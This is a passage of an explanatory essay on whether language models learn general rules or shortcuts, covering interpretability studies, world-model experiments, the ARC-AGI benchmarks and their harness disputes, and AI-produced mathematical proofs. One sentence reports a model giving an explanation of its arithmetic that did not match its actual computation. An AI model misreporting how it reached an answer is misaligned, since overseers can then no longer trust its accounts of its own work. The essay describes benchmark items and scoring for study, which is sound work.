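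Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which lies between memorizing sums and following an algorithm. They suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. But the modular-addition network learned an exact method for a similar task with a single transformer layer, which weakens the case for a new architecture. The models Nikankin's team studied also receive a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do. The team acknowledges that models with a token for each digit might work differently.

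A few heuristics can also give an exact answer when combined. If one set of neurons narrows an answer to between 155 and 164, and another determines that it ends in 8, only 158 is left. In March 2025 Anthropic found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use. Its method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation and follows how internal features affect one another. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one, which was not the computation it had used.

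Anthropic also traced how the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires two facts. The model activated features for Texas, then used them to reach Austin. When Anthropic replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that it combined two facts instead of looking up a stored reply, though the trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic said its method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so these examples do not show how often the model reasons this way.

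### Boards, streets and orbits

Researchers have also tested whether a network that only predicts sequences can learn a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produces them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the transformer's internal vectors, and when they altered the state encoded there, the predicted moves changed to match. Some later work found that the network relies on many separate heuristics. Both findings can be true, since a collection of heuristics could keep track of a board.

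Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. The paper therefore tests longer sequences. A model should allow the same continuations after two routes to the same position, and different continuations after routes to different positions.

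They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformers almost always chose a valid next turn and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the transformers' outputs, it contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. Detours also badly disrupted the transformers' navigation. The researchers concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the real street map.

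*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a good map inside the most accurate of these networks, which had learned from random walks through the streets. The network's vectors identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. In 200 tests, the researchers changed the position represented inside the network to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move when they changed nothing.

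The network made mistakes because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can take over, and the network chooses a turn that does not exist at the taxi's actual location. This happens most on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of journeys with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. Incoherent outputs therefore do not prove that the map inside the network is incoherent, although they still make the network less useful.

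A study of planetary orbits reached a similarly negative verdict. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

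where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up easily. Instead, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple program received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

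The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked them to predict the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognize that a law they could have recited applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

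*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit network's failure to how its input represented positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Each token starts with a random vector, so the network initially has no information about which positions are close together. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had still learned only an imprecise map of space, and it could not compute the force without accurate distances.

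Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δt

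next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on the current position. The network with a long history had learned something closer to Kepler's geometry than to Newton's mechanics. This was hardly a foolish choice, since it predicted orbits more accurately. But an ellipse fitted to past positions would not help with a problem in which the forces were different. The researchers chose the limit of two positions because they already knew Newton's law, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have that help. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it does not show that the network used the force in its predictions.

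### What decides whether a rule or a shortcut forms

Rules and shortcuts can develop in the same network at the same time. In modular addition, the rotation method grew gradually while the network was still relying on memorized answers. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorized part. Weight decay is a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which favours solutions that need less total weight. Without it or a similar pressure, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking.

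*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms of neural networks, describes Vikrant Varma and colleagues' explanation of why a network switches from memorizing examples to using a general rule. A memorizing circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with every new example, while the general circuit stays about as efficient, so weight decay favours the general circuit once there are enough examples. The explanation correctly predicted that a network that had already learned the rule could return to memorizing if training continued on a much smaller set of examples.

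The kind of example matters as well as the number. Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi networks that had learned from different kinds of route:

| Training routes | Intersections that the network's vectors identify reliably | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 13% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with random variations | 17% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 63% |

The networks in the last two rows have the same architecture and size. Shortest paths rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network can predict them well without a complete map. A complete map is more useful for predicting random walks. Changing the training goal also helped. A smaller network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn represented 95% of the tested street connections correctly, compared with 82% for one of the same size trained to predict only turns.

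The Othello results fit this pattern, because a network trained to predict the next move does not always need to know the whole board. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat such boards alike when learning new tasks. This happened even though the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time.

That study also compared different architectures trained on the same data. In a simple task, a marker moved left and right along five positions. The researchers tested whether each network, when it learned something new, treated two sequences alike if they ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory with each token, scored 0.78. The transformer was consistently worse at this task than the designs that keep a running state,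 which gives the architecture claim some support.

The advantage did not appear on every task. All the designs did poorly on the equivalent test for Othello. When the networks learned from further examples to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer was right 96% of the time, the LSTM 90%, and Mamba-2, a newer design with a running state, 97%. Architecture therefore affects which rules a network learns easily, but in the taxi experiments the choice of training routes mattered far more than any of these differences between designs.

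## Tests made of unfamiliar puzzles and games

In his version of the competence claim, Chollet argues that language models memorize patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, so they should fail on a new kind of problem, however simple. Gray's small networks showed that a transformer can do more than interpolate, but only in a set-up built for the purpose. Chollet's own test is meant to show whether large general models can also do more than interpolate, on problems that need no special knowledge.

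The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the test. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) limits the thesis to base models, meaning language models that do not reason before they answer. The foundation holds that these models cannot solve new tasks "even when these tasks are elementary". In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) also attribute to Chollet the view that AGI requires architectures that acquire skills efficiently and combine them in new ways, and that larger models will not be enough.

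### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Chollet released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, with 1,000 puzzles in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle with two examples, the grids contain red line segments, and the solver has to infer that these are axes of reflection and draw cyan diamond shapes symmetrically around them. The solver has two attempts, and every cell must be right.

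The design makes memorization difficult. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The foundation also keeps the official scoring puzzles private. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Children typically have this knowledge before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition.

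For five years the results fitted the thesis. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used no language model and got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which may have helped. Even so, Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had (quoted in Willison, 2024).

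The foundation credits this advance to reasoning at test time, and reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the thesis about base models has held up. The claim about architecture has held up less well, because learning to reason in writing is a change in training and use. By the foundation's own account, language models gained their first real ability to handle new problems without a new network design.

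### The second version and its fall

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules have more steps, and a later step often depends on the result of an earlier one. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24.03% |
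| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Over 96% | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | – | 91.25% |

Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models. Four teams passed 85% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen won the competition.

Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches in early 2026 and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining known operations. But the foundation had made the second version harder on purpose, and people found it harder too. Average individuals solved 77% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 60% of ARC-AGI-2, although these figures come from different groups. Scores fell for neural networks, programs that search through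 rules, and hybrid systems, and Vahdati and colleagues concluded that the cause was not any particular choice of architecture. By the end of the year, the best competition entry scored almost four times as high as the previous winner.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions do not matter. The foundation's instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise explain only how to reply. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning.

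*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called cd82. The screen contains a brush and a canvas, and the brush can stamp its colour onto a three-by-four-cell patch of the canvas. Each stamp also changes one cell of a counter elsewhere on the screen. A new player sees only coloured cells, and has to work out which are the brush and which are the canvas, and what state completes the level.

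Some games also hide information that the player has to infer over several moves. In tu93, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of an allowance of moves is left. With an allowance of M, the bar after n moves has this many lit cells, rounded to the nearest whole number:

64 × (M − n) / M

If the bar shrinks to 63 cells after one move, the allowance could be anything from 43 to 127. If it shrinks to 61 after the second move, the allowance must be between 43 and 51, and the true figure is 50.

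The foundation's developers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from one another. As a test, they asked whether a program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed easier opening levels. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of ls20, one of the public games.

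Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, which does not show that a typical person can solve all of them.

### How the score works

The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For a level that the AI completes,

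level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. The baseline comes from ranking everyone who completed the level by number of actions and taking the person in the middle, or just below the middle if the number of people is even. A level that the AI does not complete scores zero. Thinking and calculation do not count as actions.

Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player learned earlier. For a game with n levels and level scores S₁ to Sₙ,

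game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on early levels cannot make up for failing later ones. The final result is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels. A model matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its game score is 2.25/15, or 15%. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%. A low score can therefore mean that a model learns the game slowly or that it cannot learn it at all.

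### From under 1% to 100%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Early models often noticed what a single action did but misunderstood the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and called this common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". According to Lehmann and colleagues, models also mistook a game for one they already knew, or finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

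ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called the model a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently models learn to solve new environments.

How well a typical person does is less clear. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. If that is right, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness, because its 62.7% came from the private games, which are harder than the public ones. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the estimate is plausible because many testers did not finish the games and received no credit under the scoring formula for the levels they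 missed.

### The dispute over harnesses

The foundation wants its official scores to show how a general system copes with a domain nobody has prepared it for. It compares the situation to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. So it gives all models the same instructions and no tools, and lists scores from specially designed harnesses on a separate leaderboard.

The foundation had evidence that such harnesses can mislead. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses, showed them only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from a team at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The gain on TR87 came from a person's insight into that game, which didn't help the model on BP35.

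It can be hard to tell general help from help specific to the test. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv, who started the thread, relayed a statement from the company Symbolica, which made another harness, that its harness was not specific to the test. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific and pointed to the prompts in its code.

In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model could see only its past moves and short notes, so it had to work out the game again every time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older text instead of dropping it, as it does in its own products. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

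Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so the foundation's argument against specially designed harnesses does not apply. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. Memory matters too because, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, different situations can look identical on screen, for example if a switch that is no longer visible is on in one and off in the other. A player who sees only the current screen cannot choose correctly in both cases.

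ARC Prize now publishes results for both arrangements. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores at different settings for how much it should reason support OpenAI's explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
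| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did much better with more thinking in the standard harness, but the amount of new thinking hardly mattered when its earlier reasoning was available. One would expect this if the standard harness made Astra repeat work.

The standard harness is still useful because it treats all companies' models alike, as Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, whereas each company's adapter works differently. But the adapter score is a better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, and it is more relevant to the architecture claim. The same weights produced both scores, so the gap of more than 30 points cannot come from the network's design.

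Harnesses designed for the games can raise scores even further. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 100% with Tycho, a harness that lets the model write programs to study a complete record of its play. The foundation's warning does apply here, because Lehmann and colleagues developed Tycho with five of the public games, including BP35, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

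The Schema harness, which Lehmann and colleagues also discuss, scored 98.98% on the public games. That score came from playing all of them with Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude Fable 5 to replay every game that scored below 80, and keeping the better result. This way of reporting results can raise a score but never lower it, and the human testers had only one attempt at each game.

### Rules written during play

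When Astra played unfamiliar games, it wrote their mechanics down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. ARC Prize calls these descriptions compact symbolic world models. Astra was describing a new situation and using the description to act, which a system that merely retrieved familiar answers could not easily do. The rules resemble the reusable symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the mind, but Astra wrote them in its reasoning, so they do not show how the network itself represents a game.

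Several harnesses make this process explicit. In one, Schema, the model writes its theory of the game as a Python program and tests the program against every move so far. If the program reproduces the record, the harness uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves. The harness cancels the remaining moves as soon as the game departs from the program's prediction. The model can also use a move as an experiment to distinguish between two theories.

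An accurate theory of how the game moves is not enough to win it. Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using such programs, all with Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games:

| Who builds the program | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07% |
| The model that plays the game | 85.36% |
| A helper, when the playing model asks for one | 88.49% |
| A helper, automatically after every failed prediction | 83.07% |

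With automatic repair, the programs predicted the next screen much more accurately, but the model completed fewer levels than with the helper on request. A program can predict every movement correctly without identifying the goal, and building it takes time that the model could spend playing. Each arrangement was run only once, and the differences between the three that used programs varied from game to game. With newer models, every arrangement averaged at least 98.68%, so the choice of arrangement now mainly affects the number of moves and the cost.

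A simpler method worked nearly as well. PRO-LONG, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, stores every screen, action and result in one log, which the model can search with code. It has no special component for building theories, although the models sometimes wrote programs to do this unprompted. It scored 94.6% on the public games in a single pass with Claude Fable 5. A similar approach won Fox's team first place for papers in the 2026 competition.

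### How the competition entries worked

The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition generated many artificial puzzles, trained a model with 4 billion weights on them, and then used test-time training on each new puzzle. Other successful systems relied on refinement, in which a model proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The company Poetiq applied refinement to commercial models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's system guides a model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, fixes its errors and combines the results of several independent attempts.

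*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading 2026 entries in more detail. The entry uses an open model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed heavily to fit on the competition's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model work independently, each writing and testing programs that might transform the example grids correctly. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

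For ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files, which it can consult after its context window has filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games, so all its learning about a game took place in text and files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component.

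Adding components to a system does not always improve its score. ARC Prize noted that one of the three prize-winning entries in the first stage of the 2026 competition scored highest with all its additions switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. By the final deadline, the best competition score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%, from Tufa Labs. Much smaller systems have had some success with the static puzzles, including a model with 76 million weights trained from scratch and a tiny network that runs repeatedly on its own output.

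### What practice on similar puzzles could explain

A developer can defeat the purpose of a novelty test without seeing the hidden puzzles. The developer has a model write and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the correct solutions. After millions of puzzles, most of the hidden ones will resemble something in the training data.

The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so its training data almost certainly included material about the test. This does not show how much that material improved its score,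 since knowing the colours does not reveal a puzzle's rule.

Practice can explain less of the ARC-AGI-3 results. The foundation released only 25 games publicly and gave the private ones a wider range of mechanics. A model also has to find out what each object does during play, so it can't rely on stored solutions. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of artificial games. The model might then learn to explore unfamiliar games by trying every control once, watching for counters and testing one guess at a time. This would be a general skill, but one the model had learned in training.

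The foundation argues more broadly that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and a program can check the answers exactly. It concludes that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge, while human reasoning is not. The claim about models fits the evidence from training data and altered problems, but the claim about humans is too strong. People's reasoning also depends on familiar content, as Wason's card puzzle showed, and the adults who tested the games had spent their lives using screens, tools and controls.

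Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for prior experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions in the game, not past training or the computation used during play. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence by Chollet's definition if one had practised on a million similar games and the other on none.

Cost used to be another reason to doubt that the models were efficient. Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. But the cost is falling quickly. With Tycho, GPT-6.2 Sol completed all 25 public games for about $31 in total, less than four months after Claude Opus 5 needed $2,986.

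### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving gap

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to test what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the test's subject as open-ended innovation.

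Critics can reasonably ask whether the target moves each time models reach it, and the foundation says openly that it does. It says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". This is a sensible way to design tests, and not every change was a reaction to success. Chollet announced the second version in 2022, when every language model still failed the first. But tests designed to find the remaining gap will keep finding one until none is left, so a new test is not evidence that the gap is permanent or that closing it requires a new architecture.

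The thesis has also changed. The claim that models without reasoning fail on new tasks has stayed fairly stable and still has support, but proponents have scaled back their claims about reasoning models more. In March 2026 the foundation cited these models' limited ability to cover new domains as a key reason why they fall short of AGI, and offered games without instructions as a test. It defined beating the test in advance as matching human efficiency on private games at first sight. Astra came very close in September if the Provider Adapter counts. Treating the ability to learn an unfamiliar game as unimportant after that result would change the target. Proponents could instead refine the thesis by saying that people can also invent things, and that inventing needs its own test.

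The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will be especially informative, because developers will have had little chance to practise. If existing models do well at release, it will be hard to argue that they need preparation for each new domain. If they start near zero and reach 60% within six months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, that view will remain plausible, although general improvement could produce the same rise. Low first scores would not by themselves be evidence of an architectural limit, since models also started near zero on ARC-AGI-3 and mastered it within the year.

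Mathematics also tests invention, with problems that nobody designed for AI. When the foundation's team announced the 2026 results, it described recent AI proofs as exhaustive work on problems that people had already formalized. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the models found the proofs.

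## Open mathematical problems and paid work

In 2026, language models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous. The competence claim, in its simple form, predicts that they will almost never do this, because a developer can train a model on a million puzzles that resemble the hidden ones in a test, but not on a solution that nobody has found yet.

### The results of 2026

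On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model had used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks. Larger results followed:

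| Date in 2026 | Result | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| October | The Unique Games Conjecture is true, along with 371 other results | OpenAI models |
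| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge with Claude |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, in separate proofs |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's agents proved in 88 hours that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Credit for the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

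The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. A person had a large part in discovering the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with a simpler kind of problem, then steered Claude towards one in which two ideas might be combined. By Alpöge's account, Claude supplied a key step near the end of the proof.

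Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

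These results required varying amounts of new thinking. Three of them, on polynomial maps, approximation and elliptic curves, cover most of the range.

### A map that folds space without a crease

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that inputs close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

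Claude Fable 5 found a map of three variables for which this fails:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand in a few minutes.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao (2026) explains why the map works. The map is based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different inputs can give the same cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear one. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots also move only slightly, so it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally, once a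 further condition rules out trivial rescaling of the factors.

The harder part is to turn this into a map from three-dimensional space to itself. A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients. Imposing two well-chosen equations on the coefficients leaves a three-dimensional set, but usually no polynomial change of coordinates can straighten it. Tao found that one of three possible kinds of choice for the equations gives a set that can be straightened, but he did not have a fully satisfying geometric reason for this.

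The ingredients are standard algebra, and the discovery was that they fit together in this way. Blind search would have been hopeless. For a map of this degree, the determinant is constant only if about 1,300 equations hold at once, and the three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each. Tao's explanation came after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Claude found the map.

The answer was almost certainly not in the training data. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample, and Claude replied that nobody had found one (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with a different proof checker and notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with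 prompting the question.

### An unfamiliar code in the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture is about colouring the nodes of a network. Each link has a rule under which the colour of one node fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. A solver picks a colour for one node, follows the links to work out the rest, and tries another colour if there is a contradiction. Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem is much harder when a few rules must be broken. With enough colours, he proposed, it is NP-hard even to tell a network where nearly all the rules can hold from one where hardly any can.

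The result determines the limits of approximation for many other problems. One is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Proofs in this field usually replace each node's colour with a long string of bits, built so that checking a few bits at random tends to expose a bad colouring. Mathematicians had tried several such codes. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes that experts had used. The paper also proves the best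 possible limits for Max-Cut and related problems without relying on the conjecture.

Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI model. It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. Aaronson thought at the time that humans had understood almost none of OpenAI's 372 results, though Lean had checked the Unique Games proof and some of the others.

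Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the proof in September. The AI model had much human work to build on, but the proof centres on a new code, which is hard to describe as recall. OpenAI has said little about how many other constructions its models tried first.

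### Record curves from a known method

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study the solutions where x and y are both fractions. Simple algebra can generate more of these solutions from a few known ones. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank.

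Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Claude needed only days to beat a record that had taken people years. Three curves of rank at least 32 followed. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the equation of one of them, which has a 71-digit coefficient, and lists 32 independent solutions.

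The word "search" fits here. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimated that the searchers had tried about 10¹⁹ curves, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. That is more than three billion billion for each curve of rank 32. All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface to produce curves that tend to have a high rank. Li found several other useful surfaces from August onwards. But settling whether ranks have a limit seems to need a new idea, and Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the record curves, saw no hint that any person or computer had one.

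### Search and understanding

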